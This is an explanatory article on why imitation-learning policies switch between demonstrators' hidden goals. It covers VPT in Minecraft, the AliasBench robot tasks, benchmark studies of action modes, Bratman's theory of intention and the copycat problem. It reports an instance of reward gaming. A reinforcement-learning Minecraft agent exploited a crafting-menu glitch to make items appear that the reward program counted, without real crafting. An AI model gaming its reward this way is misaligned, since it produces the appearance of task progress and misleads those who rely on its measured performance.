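# Goal switching and incoherent intentions in policies that imitate people with conflicting aims

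## Learning from people whose aims are not recorded

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of people acting. Engineers have used it for aircraft, self-driving cars, board games and video games, often because learning the same skills by trial and error would take too long. The records contain what each person saw and did, but seldom what the person was trying to achieve. When people with conflicting aims pass through similar situations, a program that copies all of them may achieve none of their aims, even though each person pursued only one.

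Suppose two people playing Minecraft, a video game about digging, gathering and building, are standing in front of the same clump of trees. One wants wood for a house and walks up to the nearest trunk, while the other is looking for a cave and walks past the trees. Their screens look alike before they move, but their next actions differ, and neither recording contains the reason for the difference.

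A *policy* is a rule, here a trained neural network, that gives the probability of each action in the current situation. A *demonstrator* is a person whose behaviour the policy copies. An *observation* is what the policy receives at one moment, such as a frame of video in Minecraft, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one episode of play. The *hidden goal* is the demonstrator's aim, which shaped the actions but is missing from the data.

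*Behavioural cloning* is the plainest form of imitation learning. It trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's next action from the observations so far. For one trajectory of length T, training makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here π is the policy, θ is the network's adjustable weights, a_t is the action the demonstrator took at time t, and o_1 to o_t are the observations up to that time. A *memoryless* policy uses only the present observation, o_t. If the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, that moment adds about 0.1 to the sum, and if it gave a probability of 0.1, the moment adds about 2.3, whether or not the house ever gets built.

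### Turning video into training data

Many videos of people playing Minecraft are available online, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play normally while software logged their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that estimates the action at each frame of a video. The task is fairly easy because the network is given the frames after the action as well as those before it. For example, if the view swings to the right from one frame to the next, the player moved the mouse to the right. On contractor play held back for testing, the model got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

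The team then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. They filtered out footage from other modes of the game and footage with overlays, such as the player's face or a channel logo, which left about 70,000 hours. They used the inverse dynamics model to label this footage with actions, then trained a policy on it by behavioural cloning, using the loss above with the estimated actions in place of recorded ones.

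The inverse dynamics model recovers players' actions but not their aims. Baker and colleagues note that a cloned policy therefore has to infer the player's intent from past frames alone, and they offer this as one reason why cloning needs so much data. Trained on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a cloned policy. They think this is probably because the game's mechanics are far simpler than the range of things people do in it. Hidden goals must account for part of the difference, but players' differing skills and habits also contribute.

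The later frames of a video often show what the player was trying to do. Ten minutes on, one of the two players has a house and the other is underground. The inverse dynamics model receives some of the frames that follow each action, but it outputs only keys and mouse movements. The policy has to predict what to do at the trees without later frames, both in training and in its own play, where those frames do not yet exist. The finished policy also has no input through which a user could ask for a house. It produced recognisable Minecraft play, though in free play it made basic items at a small fraction of the contractors' rate.

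### Routes, goals and averages

Demonstrators who act differently in the same place may still have the same goal. For example, two players heading for the cave may pass a tree on opposite sides. Passing on each side is a *mode*, a family of similar behaviours in the data, and both modes serve one goal. The wood-gatherer and the cave-seeker also produce two modes, but these serve different goals that compete for the same playing time. A recording of the next few seconds looks much the same in both cases, with some people going left and others going right.

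A policy that mixes two routes round a tree has a problem only until it passes the tree, because the routes then merge and progress along either one counts. A policy that mixes two incompatible goals never reaches such a point. If one goal is to find a cave and the other is to build a house, steps towards the cave take the policy away from the wood it needs for the house, and a half-built house doesn't help it find a cave.

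How the policy mixes them depends on the loss and on what the network can output. Suppose half the players veer 30 degrees left of a tree and half veer 30 degrees right, and the network must output a single angle and is trained to minimise the squared error. The best single angle is the mean, zero degrees, which steers into the tree even though no player in the data did so. The same thing happens with the logarithmic loss above if the network can express only one peak of probability, such as a single bell curve, because the best-fitting bell curve is centred on the mean.

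A network that can express two peaks escapes this. It learns that left and right each have a probability of one half, and the program that runs it draws one of them. Every action is now one that some demonstrator really took. For a memoryless policy that fits the data perfectly, the probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid o)\, p(a \mid o, g)$$

where g runs over the hidden goals, p(g | o) is the share of demonstrators with goal g among those who met observation o, and p(a | o, g) is how often people with that goal took action a there. Drawing an action from this mixture amounts to drawing a goal and then acting on it for a single moment. At the next frame the program draws again, and nothing ties the new draw to the old one.

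If two goals are equally common and the observations give no hint of which is in play, ten actions sampled in a row have a 1 in 512 chance of all serving the same goal. At Minecraft's 20 frames a second, ten actions take half a second. Sampling therefore avoids individual actions that nobody took, but it still produces sequences that nobody followed. Always taking the most probable action may not solve this either, because the most common goal can change from place to place. Most players at the trees may want wood, while most players ten paces on are heading for the cave.

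The calculation is a worst case. In practice, the situation often makes the goal clear. Nearly everyone facing a half-cut tree trunk is gathering wood, so p(g | o) is close to one for that goal, and even a memoryless policy will tend to finish the cut. Goal switching arises in situations that people with different aims share, and its frequency depends on how common those situations are and how long the policy stays in them.

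### What the copy lacks

The single-minded players have something that carries over from one moment to the next, which in everyday language is called an intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) fits the problem well. Bratman argues that people form intentions for the future partly because thinking takes time, and partly because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday does not reconsider the trip every hour. The intention is part of a partial plan, so they still have to work out how to get to the airport, and they can rule out options that conflict with the rest of the plan, such as an afternoon limousine when they are meeting a friend that afternoon.

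None of this works if the intention is always open for review, so Bratman makes resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention. Someone who learns that a plan is impossible still has to reconsider it, but someone who learns one more reason in its favour does not. Other news can prompt reconsideration without requiring it, as when a person who has chosen a play over a piano concert finds at the theatre that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering takes time and effort, so it can be reasonable to watch the play even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the concert. But if a change of plan is obviously worth the trouble, Bratman holds that the person should reconsider. He conjectures that a machine's designers have a simpler task, because they can choose whichever habits of reconsideration work best in the long run and build them in.

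*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned parts of this account into formal logic. Its central notion is the persistent goal, which *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) restates. An agent has a persistent goal that p be true when it believes that p is false now, has chosen that p be true later, and will not give up that choice until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. An intention is a persistent goal of having acted in a certain way. Munindar Singh found faults in the theory, including that it never allows an agent to intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Creel and colleagues repair these faults and keep the rule that is relevant here, about when an agent may drop a goal.

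A player who followed that rule alone would keep cutting wood for a house even after finding an empty one. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes this as fanatical commitment. It contrasts this with relativised commitment, also available in Cohen and Levesque's theory, which allows the agent to drop the goal when it believes that a stated condition holds. For the player cutting wood, the condition might be that a house is no longer needed.

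A trained network need not have beliefs or make choices in the sense these theories require, but we can still use the theories to judge its behaviour. The test is whether an agent that reasonably held one persistent goal would have acted the same way, given the information received so far. A player who leaves the trees because night has fallen and zombies are coming passes the test, as does one who stops cutting wood on finding an empty house, because both changes of mind are justified. Four kinds of behaviour fail the test.

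| Term | Meaning | Minecraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Changing from one goal or mode to another within an episode, without new information that justifies it | The policy gathers half the wood for a house, then sets off for a cave and explores it |
| Dithering | Switching back and forth so often that progress stalls | The policy steps towards the trees, then towards the cave, then towards the trees again, and reaches neither |
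| Abandonment | Dropping an unfinished goal, without new information that justifies it, and taking up no other | The policy puts up three walls of a house and then stands idle |
| Aimless wandering | Acting with no goal that any long stretch of the behaviour serves | The policy walks, picks a flower, digs two blocks, turns round and walks on |

An observer who sees only a short clip can misjudge whether a player has changed goals. A player who walks away from a half-built house, for example, may be fetching sand for the windows. People can also change a smaller plan while keeping the larger one it serves. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes a law student who drops criminal law for tort law but keeps working towards the same degree. Similarly, a policy that starts round the left of a tree and then crosses to the right has switched modes, but it may still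 reach the cave it was heading for.

The same essay discusses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre that is similar to what a cloned policy does. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and he cannot rank one above the other. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Bratman calls this shuffling. The fault lies in the sequence of decisions, since each one alone rests on something the young man cares about. Likewise, each action of a sampled copy is one that a demonstrator might have taken at that point, but the whole sequence matches no demonstrator's behavior. Unlike the young man, a memoryless policy switches goals without reconsidering. People sometimes drop plans without reconsidering them too, and Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's idea of reasonable stability needs a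 supplement to cover such cases.

### How persistent the demonstrators are

People sometimes switch goals, so a policy that imitates them faithfully should do so about as often, and for similar reasons. The right standard for its rate of switching is therefore the demonstrators' rate.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models how people infer someone else's goal from their actions. In the model, the observer estimates how likely the actions would be under each possible goal, then weights these estimates by how plausible each goal was beforehand to get a probability for each. If people can do this, actions carry a good deal of information about hidden goals, though how long people keep their own goals is a separate question.

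In *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), 50 students moved a figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as they could. They knew that random drift would sometimes push the figure off course. In the last round, as soon as a student made a move that favoured one restaurant, the program deliberately pushed the figure back so that the other was nearer. Thirty-five of the 50 students still went to their original choice, even though this took more steps. A simulated agent that maximised expected reward never did this in 50 runs of the same task.

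The other 15 students changed destination. Cheng and colleagues suggest slips, weakness of will and sensible replanning as possible reasons, but the data do not distinguish between them. At least some of the changes were justified, since the push had made the other restaurant the better choice. A policy that never changed course after such a push would imitate the students less faithfully than one that did so three times in ten.

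People also tended to abandon a goal when a new one was much closer. In another experiment, 20 people collected a series of dots. Two dots were on the screen at any time, one left over from the previous round and one new. People still went for the old dot 17% of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but they went for the new dot only 4% of the time when the new dot was five steps farther away.

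People also took time to commit to a goal. At some forks, one path led to a single restaurant, while the other was equally short and kept both restaurants reachable. When the fork came four steps into the route, people chose the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time, and 64% of the time in an online repeat. When the fork came at the start, online players chose that path only 34% of the time. So a person may not yet have a goal when a recording begins, and a policy that delays committing at the start may only be doing what its demonstrators did.

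These were tiny worlds with two equal prizes and routes of 20 steps or fewer, so we can infer little from them about how often someone changes plans in an hour of Minecraft. Another of the experiments still helps in working out what a memoryless copy would get wrong. In it, the push left the figure equally far from both restaurants, and 19 of the 20 people kept their original destination. If many such players, half of them heading for each restaurant, were all pushed back to the same square, half would then go one way and half the other. A memoryless policy trained on their moves would learn those proportions perfectly, but it would keep to its earlier destination only 50% of the time, compared with 95% for the people.

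## Where trained policies waver and where they do not

In theory, a policy without memory wavers wherever people with different aims pass through the same situation. But most trained policies have some memory, and most situations offer some clue to what should come next, so experiments are needed to measure how much wavering remains. Their results seem to conflict. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLA*, found that robot policies using only the current camera image failed nine times out of ten. Adding half a second of past images, suitably processed, made them five times as successful. But Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, looked for competing modes in policies trained on standard robot benchmarks and found none.

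### Free play in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues ran VPT, their cloned Minecraft policy, for 2,500 one-hour episodes, each in a new world. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the human contractors made 5.44. Players need a crafting table to make most tools, and a proficient player can make one within a minute of starting.

In the meantime, the policy cut down trees, picked flowers and made dyes from them, hunted animals, ate berries, swam, and took items from village chests. These activities don't show that it wandered aimlessly, because the list pools many episodes, and a player with a firm plan also stops to eat. Item counts can't show how often the policy started on a table and then switched to something else.

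Part of the gap may be unrelated to goals. Baker and colleagues also trained smaller networks on the same videos. The smallest, with 71 million adjustable weights, did better in free play than the main one, with 500 million, even though it was worse at predicting what players in the web videos did next. They suggest that the larger network had fitted visual quirks of the web footage that are absent when the policy plays the game. After a little further training on contractors' recordings, which came from the same game software as the tests, the larger network did better than the smallest.

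The contractors are also an imperfect baseline, because the policy learned to imitate other people. If players in web videos spend more time exploring or decorating, a faithful copy will make fewer tables than the contractors, however persistent it is.

Baker and colleagues then continued training VPT on narrower sets of recordings (fine-tuning). One set contained web videos whose descriptions included phrases such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". VPT had already trained on these videos, so fine-tuning only put more emphasis on what people do at the start of a game. Afterward, VPT made 2.5 times as many tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs, but it showed no new skills. It still made only about half a table an hour, far fewer than the contractors.

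The other set came from contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house. After training on it, the policy made 213 times as many tables as before and began to make wooden and stone tools. The shared goal may explain this improvement, but the recordings also showed skilled players, used the same game software as the tests, and included actual keypresses instead of estimated ones. Any of these differences could have helped. If the factor of 213 applies to the hourly rate of 0.19, the policy was making about 40 tables an hour, when one is usually enough for a house. This suggests that it had become very good at an early step of house-building, but not that it would keep working until it finished a house.

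A more direct test is to give the policy a goal and see how its behaviour changes. In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a version of the policy with captions of the players' commentary as an extra input, then gave it sentences such as "I'm going to chop wood" during play. The policy collected more wood when the sentence mentioned wood, and more seeds when it mentioned seeds. When the sentence was "I'm going to make a house", they saw no convincing sign of extra progress towards a house. The captions may have been too weak a signal for a project that large, or the policy may have lacked the skills to build one.

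None of this shows how much of the gap comes from missing goals and how much from missing skill, but a closer look at single episodes could. A policy that has enough planks and opens the crafting menu but then fumbles lacks skill, while one that keeps leaving wood half-gathered to pick flowers, more often than the people it copied did, lacks persistence.

### One goal, with rewards

Baker and colleagues gave VPT a single goal through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Starting from the version they had fine-tuned on early-game videos, they rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, from logs through iron to diamonds. They allowed ten minutes per attempt, though even proficient players usually need more than 20 for the whole sequence. By the end of training, VPT made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds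 in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same task managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

An agent that kept switching goals could hardly reach these numbers. But the rewards changed the trained agent's skill as well as its goal, since it practised for about 1.4 million episodes. A clear goal was also not enough without the right skills to build on. With the same rewards, an agent that started from the broad policy got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces but never smelted iron, and one that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably.

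Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report another obstacle in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes. The agent that started from the broad policy discovered a glitch. If it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared without any crafting, and the reward program counted it. The item could not be used to make anything else. According to the collection, the VPT researchers thought this was the main reason the agent failed to learn even the steps before a pickaxe. That seems to conflict with the original paper, in which the same kind of agent mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. The agent that started from early-game videos avoided the problem, and the researchers guess that it already had a stronger habit of crafting properly.

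Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied the agent this training produced and called its behaviour "very consistent". It walks to the nearest tree, chops four logs, then continues through the sequence by crafting and mining. It does this even though its memory covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, and a successful attempt takes three to ten minutes.

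The agent can often see what it would otherwise need to remember. A player who has a stone pickaxe and no iron one needs iron ore, whatever happened earlier. The tools are often on the screen, although the agent also coped when they were in a part of the inventory that shows only when the menu is open. Jucys and colleagues found that the past frames with the most weight in the network's calculations were the latest three or four, plus a few older ones that marked progress, such as a pop-up message after the agent made a stone pickaxe. They speculate that the older frames may help the agent identify its stage in the task.

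With its memory reset at every step, the agent barely managed to chop a single log and could not craft at all. This network relied on its memory, but one trained without memory might have learned to make better use of the current frame.

The agent tends to attack villagers in brown clothes who stand still under leaves, apparently because they look like tree trunks. In another experiment, the researchers gave it a nearly even choice by placing one such villager on each side of it at equal distances. In roughly 100 runs from the same start, it went left in about half and right in about half, and ignored both villagers in a few. The policy therefore still had two modes after reinforcement learning, but the agent generally followed one of them to the end. A likely reason is that the first step towards one villager makes that villager look larger and nearer, which breaks the tie.

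The agent still abandoned tasks partway through, but very rarely. In one test it began with enough logs for a crafting table. On the first try it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to look for trees. The researchers then needed over 500 episodes to see this again, and in most of the others the agent crafted the logs and carried on.

### Images that hide the next step

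In one of Lian and colleagues' robot tasks, an arm moves a slice of bread from a plate to a skillet and then back to the plate. Pictures of the gripper holding the bread look almost the same on both trips. This is an example of *aliasing*, in which two situations look the same to the policy but call for different actions.

They built AliasBench, a set of 12 simulated tasks, around such moments. In four tasks, an object goes somewhere and comes back, as the bread does. In three, the destination depends on where the object came from. In two, one robot hand passes an object to the other, and the picture at the handover doesn't show which way the object is going. In the last three, a brief clue, such as a flash on a block, shows which object to pick or where to put it.

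Lian and colleagues checked that the images were ambiguous by using an existing vision-language network to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. For each image from an ambiguous stretch, they found the five most similar images. On average, 49.7% of these neighbours came from a moment with a different intent, meaning a different next step in the task. With a second network, the figure was 51.3%. Both are about what chance would produce with two possible intents. A policy might still use details that these networks ignore, so the check suggests that the clues to the intent are weak but doesn't prove that there are none.

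The policies in the test were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output an *action chunk*, a sequence of future actions. After carrying out some or all of a chunk, the policy produces a new one from the latest images. All versions trained on 100 demonstrations per task. The table gives their success rates in percent.

| Images available to the policy | Out and back | Depends on origin | Handover | Passing clue | All 12 tasks |
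|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 6.0 | 15.7 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Plus the last 4 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| Plus 4 spread over the last 16 | 31.8 | 47.3 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| Plus the last 16, through a history encoder | 49.3 | 74.7 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 45.8 |

At 30 images a second, the last four images cover about an eighth of a second and the last 16 about half a second. Spreading the same number of images over a longer period nearly tripled the success rate, so the length of time covered mattered more than the number of images. Feeding all 16 images directly into the main network required more computer memory than was available for training. IntentVLA, the policy in the last row, instead passes them through a separate network that compresses each image into a few summary vectors. Its advantage over the policy that uses sampled images comes from making better use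 of the same half-second.

Success rates alone do not show whether a policy switched. Lian and colleagues therefore also measured how far successive chunks contradict each other. Suppose a chunk covers 16 steps and the policy produces a new one after eight. Both chunks then contain a prediction for each of the last eight steps of the old chunk, and the measure is the average squared distance between the two predictions:

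$$\mathrm{ICC}_t = \frac{1}{H-r}\sum_{j=r}^{H-1}\left\lVert \hat a^{(t)}_{t+j}-\hat a^{(t+r)}_{t+j}\right\rVert_2^2$$

H is the length of a chunk, r is the number of steps before the next chunk, and the bracketed superscript gives the time at which the policy made the prediction. In the ambiguous stretches, the average conflict was 0.219 for the policy with four sampled images and 0.181 for IntentVLA, about 17% lower. IntentVLA had less conflict in all 12 tasks. The comparison did not include the policy that used only the current image.

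The measure gives a good score to a policy that steadily carries the bread to the wrong place, and a bad score to one that changes course because the bread has slipped. The drop in conflict is also small next to the rise in success from 28.1% to 45.8%. Much of that rise may have come from choosing the right continuation more often, and less from sticking to one. A policy that chose between two destinations at random would still be wrong half the time, even if it never changed course afterwards.

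In most of these tasks the competing intents belong to different stages or versions of one job, so they are only a partial stand-in for people with conflicting aims. A test with real robot arms comes closer. Four snacks lay on a table, and the robot had to put them in a bag. Any snack would do as the next target, provided that the robot kept to it. Lian and colleagues calculate how often two successive chunks would pursue different intents if the policy chose afresh each time:

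$$P_{\text{switch}} = 1-\sum_z p_t(z)\,p_{t+r}(z)$$

where p_t(z) is the probability of intent z at time t. With four equally likely snacks, the result is three in four. In practice the nearest snack is a more likely target than the others, which lowers the figure. Over 50 trials each, the policy with only the current image bagged an average of 1.20 snacks and IntentVLA bagged 1.86. Clumsy grasping would also lower these numbers, and the researchers counted snacks, not changes of target.

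The gains were smaller on three existing benchmarks that were not designed around ambiguity. Success rose from 65.3% to 72.9% on one, from 96.5% to 98.6% on another, and from 47.8% to 57.0% on the third. Success fell from 83.0% to 70.8% on one task, putting a spoon on a towel, where the current image shows nearly everything the robot needs.

### Benchmarks without competing modes

Pan and colleagues compared *generative policies*, which draw each action from a learned distribution, with *regression policies*, which output one action and train on squared error. Both kinds used the same network designs. Regression did about as well on nearly all of the 28 benchmarks tested, and fell clearly behind only on a few tasks that demand high precision, such as exact insertion. This casts doubt on a popular explanation for the success of generative policies. Many robotics researchers had assumed that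 the demonstrations in standard benchmarks are full of competing modes, such as going left or going right, which a generative policy can keep apart but a regression policy would average.

They then looked for distinct modes in the states where modes seemed most likely. In the Push-T task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and when the robot is on the block's axis of symmetry, going left is as good as going right. All the action sequences they sampled from the policy there went to the same side. In the Kitchen task, the demonstrators did several chores in different orders, yet samples from the starting state did not form separate clusters for the different first chores.

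Pan and colleagues averaged 64 samples at each decision and executed the average. This would sharply reduce success if a policy had distinct modes, but compared with ordinary sampling, success fell only from 97% to 95% in Push-T, 99% to 97% in Kitchen, and 80% to 76% in Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task.

In a less clear-cut test, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a trained policy that ran without randomness, which should remove any competing modes. Generative policies still outperformed regression policies, 72% to 64%, so Pan and colleagues are right to conclude that competing modes can't explain the whole advantage. But the lead shrank to eight points from 20 with the human demonstrations (78% to 58%), so modes that the other tests missed may have accounted for part of it. The lead may also have shrunk because the recordings were easier for a regression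 policy to copy.

Pan and colleagues credit the advantage to the way generative policies calculate an action. These policies start from noise and refine the action in several steps, and training corrects every step. A simpler two-step policy, which adds noise during training but not in use, performed about as well as the full generative policies. It always outputs the same action for the same observation, so it cannot represent two modes. In unfamiliar situations, its actions stayed closer to plausible ones than a regression policy's did.

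They attribute the absence of modes to rich observations and sparse data. An observation may consist of a whole image or dozens of numbers, such as the positions of joints and objects. Even a coarse grid with two points per dimension has 2^d points in d dimensions, or about a million in 20. Demonstrators therefore rarely take conflicting actions from nearly the same observation. If one went left when the block lay at 31 degrees and another went right when it lay at 33, a network can learn to switch abruptly from left to right between those angles, without needing two peaks in its distribution over actions at either one. This fits the Kitchen results, where policies without randomness did the chores in about as many different orders over 1,000 runs as generative policies did.

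However, rich observations can hide a conflict without resolving it. AliasBench also has detailed images and only 100 demonstrations per task, so a network could learn to tell its training examples apart by tiny differences, such as the exact angle of the gripper. But that angle may have nothing to do with whether the bread is on its way to the skillet, so in a new episode a rule based on it amounts to a guess. A guess does no harm in Push-T, where either side works and the next image shows which way the robot has gone, but in the bread task the guess may be wrong and the next image may be just as ambiguous.

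Pan and colleagues also studied mostly single tasks. Their tests with many tasks used written instructions, which supply the goal. Their findings don't show how often competing modes appear when one policy learns many tasks. A policy cloned from all kinds of Minecraft play is an extreme case of this.

### When wavering appears

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from 40,000 hours of play in more than 1,000 games. Despite this variety, they found no benefit from giving it more than one past frame. They think the screen in an action game shows enough to determine the right response. For example, a player who faces a monster fights it, and one at the edge of a gap jumps. But they chose their 30 test tasks so that the opening image would make the task clear, so the tests are unlikely to reveal whether the policy switches between goals when the screen doesn't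 settle which one to pursue. They say the policy only reacts to what is in front of it and can't plan over long horizons. It also played more consistently when it predicted 16 actions at a time than when it predicted one, so choosing each action separately did cause some inconsistency.

Other policies use a longer history. *P2P*, a game policy that *Cortex* (2026) describes, uses 200 past frames and was trained on more than 8,300 hours of play, with the players' earlier actions as an extra input. This history gives the policy more evidence for inferring a goal, but does not prove that it keeps to one.

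The conflicting results are consistent with each other if policies waver only when four conditions hold at once. The demonstrations must contain several goals or stages, these must share some situations, the current observation must give only weak cues about which one applies, and the policy's memory must be too short to include an earlier, better cue.

| Case | Goals or stages | Cues in shared situations | Memory | Result |
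|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT in free play | Many | Often weak | About 6 seconds | Few tables; nobody counted switches |
| VPT after reinforcement learning | One goal, many stages | Tools and surroundings show the stage | About 6 seconds | Consistent behaviour |
| AliasBench, current image only | Two or more | Weak by design | None | 9.0% success |
| AliasBench, history encoder | Two or more | Weak by design | About half a second | 45.8% success |
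| Benchmarks of Pan and colleagues | Usually one goal, sometimes several routes or orders | Usually strong, or either choice works | Varies | No distinct modes found |
| NitroGen's test tasks | One per test | Strong by design | One frame | No gain from more frames |

How much harm wavering does also depends on whether the alternatives serve the same goal. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents a method that trains a policy to be more decisive than its imperfect human teachers. The method struggles when people reach the same goal in different styles, and the paper describes different goals as a more severe form of this problem.

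A policy needs enough memory to reach back to the last clear cue about what it should be doing. In AliasBench, half a second is often enough for the robot. In Minecraft, a player may mark out the walls of a house and then spend ten minutes fetching sand, and a policy with six seconds of memory would lose that cue long before it reached the sand.

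## Using the past to keep to one goal

A Minecraft player's screen may not show that they are on a trip to fetch sand, but their past actions give a clue to their goal. A player who has walked past three caves without going in, for example, is probably not looking for a cave. A policy can use the same kind of evidence if it receives its own past actions, or enough past frames to infer them. It learns in training to predict a demonstrator's later actions partly from the earlier ones, and when it plays, it predicts its next action from its own earlier actions in the same way.

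### How a chance action becomes a commitment

Suppose half the demonstrators have goal 1 and half have goal 2. At each step they choose between two actions, a and b. People with goal 1 choose a with probability 0.8, people with goal 2 choose it with probability 0.2, and nothing on the screen gives the goal away. A policy that fits this data perfectly starts by choosing a half the time. If it happens to draw a, Bayes' rule gives

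$$P(\text{goal 1} \mid a) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The probability that the next action is also a is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

| Actions so far | Probability of goal 1 | Probability that the next action is a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| a, a | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| a, a, a | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Each *a* multiplies the odds of goal 1 by four, and each *b* divides them by four. The network doesn't have to represent goals or apply Bayes' rule explicitly, because any method that predicts the next action perfectly must produce the numbers in the last column.

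The policy never selects a goal at any particular step. After one a, the probability of goal 1 is 0.8. It then has a 68% chance of rising to 0.94 and a 32% chance of falling back to 0.5, so its expected value stays at 0.8. But the probability cannot keep making large moves in both directions forever, and it settles near zero or one as evidence builds up.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive actions shows why this works:

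$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}) = P(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \sum_g p(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid g)$$

The right-hand side describes someone who draws a goal once and keeps it for the whole episode. A perfect model that sees the full history therefore produces the same mixture of whole trajectories as the demonstrators, even though it samples one action at a time. Over ten steps, 88% of its trajectories contain at least seven of the same action, compared with 34% for a memoryless policy, which chooses action a half the time at every step.

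One in five episodes that begin with *a* still settle on goal 2. This matches the demonstrators, since a fifth of those who start with *a* have goal 2. A faithful copy can therefore change direction early in an episode.

### Short windows and early slips

In practice, a policy receives only a limited stretch of its history, called its *context window*. Once the actions that pointed to one goal have dropped out of the window, the policy may again be equally likely to pursue either goal. VPT's window covers 6.4 seconds, so this could happen after a seven-second walk across open ground.

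Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, tested how the number of observations a robot's policy receives affects its memory. The robot had to push a block to the centre of a table, move away, and then push the block back to its starting position. Policies that received four or eight observations usually managed the pushing but often returned the block to the wrong place. Policies that received up to 80 observations usually chose the right place when they managed the pushing. But with half the usual training data, these policies often failed at the pushing itself and did worse overall than policies that received fewer observations.

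A long window can also preserve the policy's mistakes. Suppose people with goal 1 choose action a 99% of the time and people with goal 2 choose it 1% of the time. Seeing action a once makes goal 1 99% likely, but a single action b then brings the odds back to even. An imperfect network will sometimes produce a b that a person with goal 1 would not have chosen, and the policy may then settle on goal 2. This is harmless if either goal is acceptable, but not if a user asked for goal 1 or the policy has already built half a house that is now out of view.

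A language model's earlier mistakes can make it more likely to make new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened even with larger models, but not with models that reasoned at length before answering. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because models are trained to predict likely continuations, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. If the model is viewed as imitating a person, the errors are evidence that this person is careless.

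### Repeating the last action

A policy with access to history may also learn a shortcut that has nothing to do with goals. In *causal confusion*, a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, but on the road it will not start braking, because the light comes on only once it brakes.

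Past actions can mislead a policy in the same way. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's past positions. That policy was better at predicting what drivers did in recordings held back from training. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other policy did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

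Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. In a recording of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green, a rule that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when the driver switches from the brake to the accelerator. The rule therefore does very well in training, but a car that follows it never leaves the light. Wen and colleagues cloned policies for six simulated robots and found that each policy's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's was. With some of the cloned policies, a running robot never started to move.

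An agent committed to a goal changes its actions as the situation requires. A driver committed to getting home, for example, brakes at a red light and accelerates when it turns green. A copycat policy repeats its previous action, so smooth, repetitive behaviour is weak evidence that a policy has a persistent goal.

Later research suggests that copying depends heavily on the training method and the data. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that regression policies relied too much on past actions, but that diffusion policies, a common kind of generative policy, relied on them too little. They trained diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, and report that this tripled the success rate of policies with long histories. Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the effects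 of each part of this method, and found that some of the benefit came from another step, training the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freezing it.

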